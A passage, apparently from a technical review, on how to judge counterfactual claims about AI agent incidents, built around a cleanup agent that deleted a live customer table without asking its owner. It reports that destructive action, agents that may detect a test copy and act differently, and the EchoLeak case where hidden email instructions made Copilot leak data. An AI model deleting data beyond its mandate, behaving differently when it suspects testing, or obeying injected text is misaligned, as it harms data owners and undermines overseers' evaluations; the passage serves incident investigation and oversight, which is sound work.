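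This can easily happen with the two deleted tables. Suppose the agent deleted the customer table first, and each state lists which tables still exist. In the imagined run, the check saves the customer table. Every later state in that run then includes a table that the real run had lost, so the two runs have no next state in common when the agent comes to the price list. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives the price list its ordinary survival probability of 0.80 instead of 0.33. If the analyst had described each table separately, the evidence from the second deletion would still have counted.

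| Description of the states | Gumbel-max | Bounds of Lally and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each table separately | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| One list of surviving tables | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.80 |

The facts of the incident are the same in both rows, but the Gumbel-max answer more than doubles because of a choice about how to record the outcomes. The bounds also change, though less misleadingly. For disjoint outcomes, they form a range around the ordinary probability because some noise models link the randomness behind different outcomes.

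Kazemi and colleagues propose restricting the search to imagined runs that the observed path still influences. Requiring influence at every step may leave almost no alternatives, so they also allow runs that can come back under the observed path's influence within k steps. On a grid path that entered the dangerous square at step 3, a policy could improve the result only when k was at least 7, which allowed the agent to reach the goal. For a sepsis patient who had neither died nor recovered, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy.

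Their epidemic model shows a drawback of the influence requirement. The model starts with one infected person, nine healthy people and 20 vaccines, and in the observed path nobody acts. The best response is to vaccinate the infected person at once, which in this model ends the outbreak. The method finds this response only after the analyst drops the requirement completely, because a world without an epidemic has so little in common with the observed one. A good safeguard may likewise take an agent far from the logged run. Reviewers shouldn't reject it for that reason, but they should state the step after which their answer is only a forecast.

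### Effects that run through other agents or people

An owner check affects the outcome only through the owner's response. The agent asks, and the table survives if the owner refuses the deletion. When several agents or people act in turn, reviewers may want to know how much of an action's effect came from the action itself and how much from the way others would have responded.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study this with a simulated AI that recommends sepsis treatments and a clinician who can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved a patient, it may have been a better treatment, or it may only have prompted the clinician to step in. They define the part of the effect that runs through the clinician as follows, with the same noise throughout:

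1. Imagine the run with the AI's alternative recommendation, and note what the clinician does at each later step.
2. Go back to the AI's real actions, but make the clinician act as in the imagined run.
3. Compare the outcome with what really happened.

Any improvement in step 3 comes from the clinician behaving differently, because the AI's own actions haven't changed. The experiments covered failed treatments where another action would very probably have led to success. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. A review that credited the whole effect to the AI's recommendation would often have been misleading.

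A second paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides an action's effect between later decisions and changes in the patient's condition. In one failed treatment, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and used mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards. The other 0.446 is how much the probability would fall if those later actions still changed but the drugs themselves had no effect on the patient's condition. Measured this way, the two parts always add up to the total effect.

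These quantities are harder to identify than an ordinary harm rate. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the effect through other agents, averaged over many runs, is unidentifiable when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Experiments don't solve the problem, because the definition combines the clinician's response to one recommendation with the patient's response to another.

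The effect in a given run can be identified if the noise terms are independent of each other and every variable satisfies "noise monotonicity". A variable satisfies this if its possible values have a known order and more noise never moves the result down that order, whatever the circumstances. This is like laying outcomes end to end along a line, so data can't reveal the right order. In a test with six agents moving through a network, assuming a wrong order could cause large errors in the estimated effects.

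For the owner check, reviewers would have to rank the possible replies, such as "approved", "refused" and "no answer", and explain why the same luck would push every owner in the same direction. Asking the owner what they would have done, or testing how owners respond to such questions, will usually be easier.

### Agents that work in text

All these methods require a finite list of states, and Lally and colleagues leave continuous and partly hidden states to future work. The squares of a grid or a few vital signs of a simulated patient can supply such a list, but a language-model agent has no ready-made one. Its situation includes everything it has read so far, which is practically never the same in two runs, so reviewers have to invent the states themselves.

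Reviewers might describe the deletion case with five yes-or-no facts: whether the table is in use, whether the ownership record is up to date, whether the agent has asked, whether the owner has approved, and whether a backup exists. That makes 32 states, or 128 combinations of state and action if the agent has four possible actions. The company would have to estimate the transition probabilities for each combination from its logs. A thousand runs may contain only a few examples of some combinations and none of others.

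A short list can also leave out something that matters. An owner who has answered ten questions today may approve the eleventh without reading it, so the next state depends on history that the five facts don't include. Oberst and Sontag's model went wrong in a similar way when it left out glucose. Adding the number of earlier questions would fix this gap, but each new fact multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer runs for each state.

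## Replaying the run from a saved state

Reviewers who still have the agent can avoid much of this modelling. They can restore it to its saved state from before the departure point, change one thing, run it repeatedly from there, and count how often the customer table is left intact. This lets them estimate the probabilities from how the agent and its tools actually behave, rather than from logs.

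### The procedure

1. Restore the state before the departure point, including the database, the files and everything the model had in front of it.
2. Verify that the prefix, the part of the run before the departure point, reproduces. Re-execute the recorded actions in the restored copy and compare every tool result with the log. If one differs, stop and find out why.
3. Apply the change. In the deletion case, switch on the owner check and leave everything else alone.
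4. Let the agent continue on its own to the end of the task. Repeat this many times from the same state, with new random draws, and record how often the table survives.
5. Do the same with the agent's original action. This is the placebo replay, and it uses the same restored state and the same software as step 4.

Replays from the saved state give two survival rates, one with the change and one without. These rates support a restart claim, such as "started again from this state, the table survives in 80% of runs with an owner check and in 70% without one". They don't settle the same-run claim about what would have happened in the original run with the change, because each replay makes new random draws and the original ones can't be recovered.

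In step 3, editing the transcript instead of restoring an earlier state can leave the agent with a history that doesn't match its environment. Suppose the agent used an old usage report at step 5 and had deleted two indexes because of it by step 20. If reviewers restore step 20 and swap a correct report into the agent's history, the indexes will still be missing from the database. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends restarting from before the error when the error also changed the environment, or correcting both the history and the environment.

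The change also shouldn't give the agent information that only the reviewers have. An instruction to "check with the owner, especially for the customer table" would do well in replays, but that wouldn't show whether owner checks work.

### What the record has to contain

A transcript isn't enough for step 1. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a replay system called SymTrace that records:

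- the task, the starting state and the runtime settings;
- every call to the model, with the full prompt, the model's settings, the tool descriptions and the response;
- every call to a tool, with its arguments and its result;
- the order of events, and which events depended on which.

The replay must also use the same program code as the original run, so the company has to keep that version. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and intercepts each call. If a call matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded result. It stops at the first mismatch. When the replay reaches the departure point, SymTrace switches to live calls.

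Playing back a recorded result gives the agent the same output it saw in the original run, but doesn't repeat the agent's changes to other systems. For example, if the log contains the reply "index deleted", playing back that reply doesn't delete the index from the restored database. Reviewers of the deletion therefore also need a snapshot of every system the agent wrote to, or a safe way to repeat the writes.

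Playing back a whole run is comparatively easy. *Chronicle* (2026) reports six recorded failures that replayed identically 20 times without calling the model. But the recorded results are valid only while the agent repeats its original actions, so steps 4 and 5 need a working model and working tools.

A snapshot can omit state that affects the replay. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a test with 24 saved states, a fixed program in place of the model, and tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that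 position too, every copy matched the original. Reviewers should therefore compare a restored copy with the original log, not just with another copy, because two copies can share the same error.

Reviewers should also compare the stored data, not only the messages. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports 284 replays of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It found four discrepancies in the stored data even though the outputs and final verdicts matched. In one pair of runs, the same call returned the same response but changed the database rows differently.

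Saving an agent's state can take little time and storage. For the coding agents in *RippleCP* (2026), a checkpoint took about 4 seconds to save and 10 to restore, and averaged 14 megabytes. Those checkpoints held files and the agent's conversation but not running processes or open tool sessions. A copy of a company's live database would be far larger.

### Why the placebo matters

Suppose the reviewers restart the cleanup task from its beginning, before the agent has looked at any table. The customer table survives in 80% of replays with an owner check and in 70% of placebo replays. Without the placebo replays, the reviewers would attribute the full 80% to the check.

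Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the placebo's harm rate of 0.30 gives a lower bound of 0.33 on the probability that the check would have saved the table in this run. The upper bound remains 1 no matter how many replays the reviewers run.

Some methods count a change as successful if at least one of several attempts succeeds. If the unchanged agent succeeds with probability s on each attempt, a worthless change passes this test with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ after n attempts:

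| Success rate of the unchanged agent | At least one success in 3 attempts | At least one success in 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 70% | 97% | 99.8% |

In the deletion case, a worthless change would appear to work almost every time if one success in five attempts were enough, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 0.998. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, uses a measure of this kind, Success@5. The measure suits that study's purpose of finding out how much an agent could gain from going back to an earlier state, but it would be a poor test of whether a particular change prevented a failure.

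How often the table is lost in placebo replays depends on where the replays start. If reviewers restart just before the delete command and the placebo repeats that command, the table is lost every time. The bounds on the probability of necessity are (p − q)/p and (1 − q)/p, where p is the loss rate with the placebo, q is the loss rate with the owner check, p + q is at least 1, and q is no higher than p. With p = 1, both bounds equal 1 − q, so reviewers can calculate the probability without a noise model. If the table survives in 60% of replays with the owner check, the probability that the check would have saved it is 0.60.

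This works because the loss was certain once the command ran, so we can't infer anything from it about how the owner would have replied. It requires that the check would have changed nothing earlier in the run, and that the restored state includes everything relevant to the owner's reply. The second condition is hard to meet with a human owner. Also, 0.60 is a probability, so it doesn't establish that this table would have survived.

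Reviewers can also let the unchanged agent choose its action again instead of repeating the delete command. If it then leaves the table intact in half of the replays, most of the 60% comes from choosing again. Repeating the recorded action tests whether that action caused the loss. Letting the agent choose again tests whether its policy did, which should matter more to a company deciding whether to install the check.

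### How often failed runs recover on their own

The rate of recovery varies too much between systems for a standard adjustment to replace the placebo. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured this rate for seven combinations of an agent system and a set of tasks, using 50 failed and 50 successful runs for each. They looked for small errors that hadn't decided the outcome on their own, restored the run at each error, and continued it once with the error left in and once with it corrected.

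| System and tasks | Failures rescued, no change | Failures rescued, with correction | Difference in points (95% interval) | Successes kept, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, knowledge questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33 to 60) | 98.0% |
| MathChat, knowledge questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (29 to 54) | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, knowledge questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (16 to 40) | 96.3% |
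| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (8 to 38) | 82.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3 to 18) | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−3 to 13) | 36.7% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11 to 3) | 40.2% |

Compared with the no-change column, the corrections have no clear effect on school mathematics and a large effect on MathChat's knowledge questions. If that column were left out, the corrections would look more effective on the mathematics than on the knowledge questions.

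Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while weaker models ran the agents in several of these systems. Part of the gain may therefore come from having a stronger model write one step, regardless of the error. A further control, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites a step that contains no error, would separate this effect from the effect of correcting the error.

Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake. As the last column shows, when Magentic-One continued its successful runs with nothing changed, only 36.7% succeeded again. If reviewers tested a new guard on such runs and saw most of them fail, they might wrongly blame the guard.

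Luan and colleagues found similar instability when they ran 200 web tasks on three agent systems. They collected 536 failures and restarted each failed run three times from the beginning. Restarts reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts but repaired only 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. So when a restart didn't repeat the original failure, it usually failed in some other way. In the deletion case, a replay that leaves the customer table intact might delete the price list instead, and reviewers need to decide in advance whether that counts as harm.

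Some repairs were luck. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The agent didn't find the weather records in any run, but in one restart it guessed 30% from general patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

Playing back the recorded prefix raised the reproduction rate from 67.97% to 80.78%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the prefix had two or three recorded events and about 26 when it had nine or more. Most prefixes were short, which lowered the average gain. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. In an audit of 72 of its judgments, people disagreed with 5 and were unsure about 3.

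An incident caused by a capable agent may well be hard to reproduce. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from a fairly strong model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found only 3 in 210 task attempts. When they replayed those three with nothing changed, the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the replays, so a placebo rate of 70%, as in the deletion case, is realistic.

### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

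The replays just described come from Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can read a failed run and repair it with one action. The tasks take place in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels. A model receives the transcript, names a step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier tool result is identical byte for byte, and executes the replacement. The original agent then continues five times. The score is its success rate minus the success rate of five placebo replays from the same step:

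score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The replacement can't contain hidden advice, because the software discards or shortens its free text.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were 5 failures that no model could repair.

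When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there as a placebo, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. This rate is surprisingly high because they had kept only failures that rarely recovered when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action. A random step often comes before the mistake, which gives the agent another chance to avoid it, while a placebo at the mistaken step repeats the mistake.

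One 44-step run illustrates this. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43:

| Step changed | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A better email (seven of the nine models that chose this step) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | A different refund amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

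The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43, probably because the agent could write the email again. The changed refund then caused failures in runs that would often have succeeded without it. A reviewer who replayed only the replacement at step 42 would see five failures and might conclude that the run could no longer have succeeded from that point.

Scoring models by replay also ranks them differently from scoring them against labels. Canale and Soulis treated the step that most of the other models had chosen as the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often, on 87% of the failures, but came eighth in actual repairs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43. The result doesn't directly test the decisive-step labels in other benchmarks, because this consensus comes from models and not from human experts, but it does show that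 a diagnosis most readers would endorse can fail as a repair.

A successful repair doesn't identify the origin of a failure, because a correction at any of several steps may work. The numbers may not apply to other agents, since 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model in a simulated office.

### Finding the last step that still matters

Reviewers who don't know which step to change can use Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, to test them all. For each step, it keeps the earlier actions as recorded, lets the unchanged agent choose that action again, runs the task to the end several times, and measures how much the failure rate falls. Other versions force a particular action, alter a tool result, edit the agent's history or switch the model from that step on.

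The difficulty is that resampling one action also resamples every later one. Suppose the agent writes a greeting, lists the tables to delete, and then deletes everything on the list, which wrongly includes one table. If the agent gets the list right in 70% of new attempts, resampling the list saves the table 70% of the time. But resampling the greeting also saves it 70% of the time, because the agent then writes a new list too. Resampling the delete command doesn't save the table, because it is already on the list.

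Shah's rule selects the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which here is the list. After that step, letting the agent choose again no longer rescues the run. The rule identifies the last good opportunity to change course, which may not be the first error. Its result also depends on the number of replays. If redrawing a late step rescues one run in ten, ten replays will miss the effect about 35% of the time, and the rule will give an earlier step.

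Testing one step at a time misleads when a failure has joint causes. Suppose the table is lost only if the agent both misreads the usage report and skips a warning, and that each mistake has a probability of 0.3 whenever the agent chooses again. Reviewers can keep either step as recorded and redraw the other:

| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of losing the table |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
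| Only one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the risk falls by 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.70. Adding these figures credits the two steps with a total reduction of 1.61, although redrawing both lowers the risk by only 0.91.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in risk from keeping that step as recorded, taken over every order in which the steps could be added. Here each step gets

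½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455

and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah tested the program on an artificial model with this structure and an extra, irrelevant step. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two causes, about 0 for the irrelevant step, and a total of 0.909. That confirms the arithmetic on a problem with a known answer. Both of Shah's tests used artificial models, and tools with real side effects are outside the method's scope.

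Shapley values divide responsibility among the steps, but engineers can't tell from them how many steps to fix. If a failure happens only when two mistakes are both made, correcting either one prevents it. If either mistake is enough to cause the failure, as with the web shop that needs both of its tables, engineers have to correct both. The two mistakes get equal Shapley values in both cases.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays a run with corrections to single steps, then to pairs, and keeps the smallest sets of corrections that restore success. The method found every such set in 90 small artificial workflows and in 24 arithmetic tasks run by four language-model agents. Replaying corrections one at a time missed every case that needed two. The method requires correct replacements for steps and knowledge of which steps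 influence which. When the researchers hid 10% of those links, it recovered the full answer in only 55% of the artificial workflows.

### A repair score without a placebo

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also replaces steps one by one, but its score doesn't control for chance recovery. A language model proposes three corrections to a step, and the step scores 1 if any of them makes the failed run succeed. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

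The tests include no run in which the step stays unchanged or the original model simply tries it again. If an agent's code failed its tests, a new version from the same model might pass without any insight into what went wrong. If each new attempt has a 5% chance of success, three attempts at each of ten steps produce at least one "responsible" step 79% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues do compare their method with others in which a model critiques and rewrites its work, but those methods get a different number of attempts and can't serve as a placebo.

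The prompt for proposing corrections also contained the correct answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. Without that answer, the success rate of proposed corrections fell from 63% to 41% on a set of difficult search questions and from 65% to 59% on medical questions. It rose by 6 percentage points on programming tasks and hardly changed in mathematics.

For the search and medical questions, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and nobody ran the agent to the end. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs from each set by hand and confirmed 91% and 86%, respectively, of those they could judge. A score of 1 doesn't show that a step caused the failure, and the 42.7% can't be compared with ReplayRCA's placebo-adjusted scores. The method can still be useful for collecting examples of improved steps.

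### How replay goes wrong

Rounding and batching make the output of hosted models vary even at temperature 0. The order in which numbers are added can change the rounding. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Batch size can change that order, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Reviewers can detect the problem by resending the recorded inputs several times and counting how often the agent takes the recorded action. The variation matters little for a restart claim, because it is part of how the agent behaves. A same-run claim that depends on reproducing the original run's chance variation exactly can't be tested on such servers.

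A provider may also have retired or updated the model since the incident. The name in the log often doesn't identify a fixed version. Luan and colleagues recorded the name "deepseek-v4-flash" but couldn't confirm which version the server had used. An update can go unnoticed if the prefix consists of recorded results, because these stay the same whichever model continues the run. Possible signs of an update are a placebo harm rate that differs from the rate in the old logs and a drop in the share of recorded actions that the model repeats. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the exact version. Otherwise, reviewers should replay soon after the incident and state which model they used.

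Live tools and people don't return to their earlier state when a run is replayed. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's server refused a request it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many requests. Comparing tool results with the log reveals such differences, but only before the departure point. After that point, reviewers have to look for errors and dates that couldn't have occurred on the day of the incident. Agents that work by clicking on a screen can lose their place if a page loads slowly. *Lost in Recovery* retries such replays up to three times and excludes those that still fail. Exclusions can bias a result, so reviewers should count them separately for the change and the placebo.

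The owner is the hardest part of the deletion case to restore. The real owner now knows about the incident and will read the next question with unusual care, which would make the check look too effective. A language model playing the owner may reply faster and more carefully than a busy person. Reviewers can compare its approvals with those in the company's logs. If real owners wrongly approve one deletion in ten and the model never does, the 80% survival rate is too high. The placebo replays don't correct this error, because the agent never asks the owner in them.

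An agent may also recognise a test copy. It might infer from a server name containing "staging", a clock showing the wrong month or an empty mailbox that nothing is at stake, and it could become more careful or more careless. One sign of this is that the agent mentions a test in its reasoning. Another is a placebo harm rate far from the usual one, such as 5% for tasks that normally go wrong 30% of the time. If the agent behaves differently in the copy, even the difference in harm rates between the change and the placebo may not carry over to real work.

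Too few replays can make a weak result look conclusive. Five successes in five replays are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 57%, the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions). Comparisons need even more data. With five replays each, an owner check that raises survival from 70% to 80% will outperform the placebo only half of the time, and a change with no effect will do so 36% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 290 replays of each.

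More replays reduce random error but not the errors that come from a bad copy. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that averaging can't in general remove a systematic shift in the results. If the simulated owner is more careful than the real one, a thousand replays will give a very precise survival rate for the company under the simulated owner, not the real one.

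## What a review should demand and how it should word its finding

Reviewers can restore a run or calculate a harm rate only if somebody kept the right records before the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store the inputs and outputs of every component, a change log for each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after use. They also list the system's configuration, including its version, temperature and random seeds, and access to the model itself, both mainly useful for reconstructing an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds a time-stamped history of changes to safety filters and tool access, stored so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

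Both papers are about finding causes in general. The table below sorts the records by the kind of claim they help to assess, and adds some that reviewers need only for counterfactual claims.

| What to keep | What reviewers can do with it | Claims it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model had in front of it at each step | Group similar runs and check what the agent had read | Rate, restart |
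| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and guards, with the date of each change | Keep different agents apart in the logs and rerun the right one | Rate, restart |
| Every tool result, including errors and people's replies | Check a replay against the original run and build a realistic stand-in for the owner | Restart |
| A snapshot of the database, files and other systems before risky commands | Restore the departure point | Restart, and same-run if everything afterwards is deterministic |
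| The probability of each logged action | Reweight old runs to fit another policy | Rate |
| The sampler's state at each token | Reproduce the agent's own random choices | The agent's part of a same-run claim |
| The outcome of every run, including harm that somebody discovers later | Calculate harm rates and bounds | Rate, and a range for a same-run claim |

Neither paper lists action probabilities or the sampler's state. Action probabilities are of limited use because a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and there are thousands of ways to phrase a question to an owner. A company can get a usable probability more easily by deciding for itself which tasks include an owner check. If it switches on the check in a random tenth of its cleanup tasks and records which ones, 3,000 tasks will include about 300 with a check, and hidden circumstances can't influence which tasks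 are selected. This small experiment supports a claim about rates better than any amount of detail about a single run.

Companies also need to keep records of the runs in which nothing went wrong, because reviewers can't calculate a harm rate from failures alone. Even a company that keeps everything listed in the table may have only a range for its same-run claim, because no record can contain the owner's answer to a question the agent never asked.

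### Cost, privacy and confidentiality

Text takes little storage. A run of 50 steps with 20,000 tokens of context at each step produces a million tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes, so a thousand such runs need about 4 gigabytes. Copying a large database before every run is expensive, but a company can instead copy just the data that a destructive command is about to affect. In the deletion case, that copy would also have served as a backup, and the company would have lost the table for an hour rather than permanently.

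Privacy is a harder problem, because full logs and snapshots contain customers' data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what is necessary and replacing names with pseudonyms, but cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from protected data. They also acknowledge that collecting less can leave too little detail to trace an incident. Pseudonyms also complicate replay, because they change what the model reads. When Chatzi and colleagues changed one character's name in a story and kept the same noise, the story ended differently.

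A sensible compromise is to keep two versions of the logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators the complete ones on request. The complete version needs restricted access, a record of who has opened it, and a deletion date.

That date matters because logs are often deleted before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose a longer period when an incident needs further investigation, and from the start when agents work with riskier tools or tasks. Write access to a live database surely qualifies, particularly since an owner may take weeks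 to notice that a table is missing. A company whose model provider stores nothing can still log the prompts it sends and the replies it receives.

Confidentiality can prevent outsiders from checking a finding even when the records exist. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, named EchoLeak, but according to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories described what happened without the information that would show why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators secure access to the same model version, either on site or through a restricted interface. If a finding rests on evidence that the public can't see, the review should at least name who examined that evidence.

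### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market by those dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

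*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events over their lifetime that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and does not mention the model's full inputs, random seeds or snapshots. Technical standards could fill in the details, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide by the company BAUER GROUP.

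*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual system logs are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log entry that reads "approved" for an owner check doesn't show whether the owner knew which table the agent meant.

The Act's incident rule comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems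 don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the article has little practical effect before then.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction has a causal link to a specific harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The draft gives no method for applying this counterfactual test, which compares the incident with a world in which there was no malfunction. The deletion easily meets the test, because the customer table would have survived without it. Reviewers shouldn't use that result as evidence that an owner check would have saved the table.

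Article 73 also forbids a provider to alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the changes to consider. Preserving this evidence is good practice even where the Act doesn't apply. Engineers who want to switch on an owner check the same afternoon should save the old configuration first, or nobody will be able to run the placebo.

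Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, under which providers would give the chain of events behind a serious incident and "a root cause analysis", and they point out that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis. Both are still in the final code of July 2025. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The first report will usually be due too early to include replays, but the final one can include them.

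California's SB 53 covers rarer and more serious events. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" and a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. "Causing" implies a counterfactual and "increased" implies a comparison, but the law doesn't specify the alternative or how to assess it. New York has adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

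The EU's draft guidance contains a counterfactual test, the other rules imply one at most, and none prescribes a method. The reporting forms don't provide one either. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template includes the question "What is the likely cause?", while the OECD's framework covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Their own template has boxes for suspected factors, including "Unknown", but no field for naming the policy that would have done better. Adding that field would improve all three.

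The company in the deletion case would probably have none of these reporting duties. A database cleanup agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU Act, and a lost table is far below California's threshold. Whether the company's reviewers have any evidence to examine depends on its contracts and logging policy.

### A form for the finding

A finding about a counterfactual needs six entries: the claim and its kind, the data, the assumptions, the answer as a value or a range, the assumption that would reverse it, and a grade. There are four grades:

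- Settled: every causal model that fits the data and the known design of the system gives the same answer. An agent with read-only access could not have deleted the table.
- Settled under a stated assumption: the answer follows if one named assumption holds, and the data can't confirm that assumption.
- Bounded: the models disagree, but the data rule out part of the range.
- Undetermined: models that fit equally well give opposite answers to the question, or the range for a probability runs all the way from 0 to 1.

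The grade applies to the claim as worded. On the same data, "the probability is at least 0.33" is a bounded answer, but "the check would more likely than not have saved the table" is undetermined.

In the deletion case, suppose the reviewers also restarted the task from the beginning 400 times with an owner check and 400 times without one, and the table survived in 320 of the replays with the check and 280 of those without it.

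| | Rate claim | Restart claim | Same-run claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | In cleanup tasks whose text doesn't say that the database is live, an owner check lowers the share of runs that destroy a live table | Restarted from the beginning of this task, the agent leaves the customer table intact in about 80% of runs with an owner check | In this run, with the same luck, an owner check would more likely than not have saved the customer table |
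| **Data** | 120 losses in 400 logged runs without a check, 20 in 100 with one | 400 replays with the check and 400 placebo replays | The same 500 logged runs |
| **Assumptions** | Nothing outside the log influenced both the check and the loss | The test copy and the simulated owner behave like the real ones | As for the rate claim; none about the noise |
| **Answer** | 20% instead of 30%, a difference of 1 to 19 points (95% interval) | 80% with the check and 70% without it, a difference of 4 to 16 points (95% interval) | Probability from 0.33 to 1, or from 0.10 to 1 with sampling error |
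| **What would reverse it** | An unlogged list of live tables that made the agent both check more and choose better | Real owners who approve deletions by mistake more often than the simulated one | Monotonicity gives 0.33, so no; a fresh draw gives 0.80, so yes |
| **Grade** | Settled under a stated assumption | Settled under a stated assumption | Undetermined |

The reversing assumption is the most useful entry for a reader who wants to challenge the finding, because it identifies what to check. The reader can test the rate claim by looking for missing attachments, and the restart claim by comparing the simulated owner's approvals with those of real owners.

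A careless review would have put all this into one sentence:

> The agent deleted the customer table because it did not consult the owner, and an owner check would have prevented the loss.

A careful one might write:

> The agent deleted the customer table without consulting its owner. In tasks of this kind, an owner check lowers the share of runs that destroy a live table from about 30% to about 20%, assuming nothing missing from the logs explains the difference. We cannot determine whether a check would have saved this table. Given these rates, the probability that it would have is between 0.33 and 1, and more runs with and without the check would not narrow this range to a single value.

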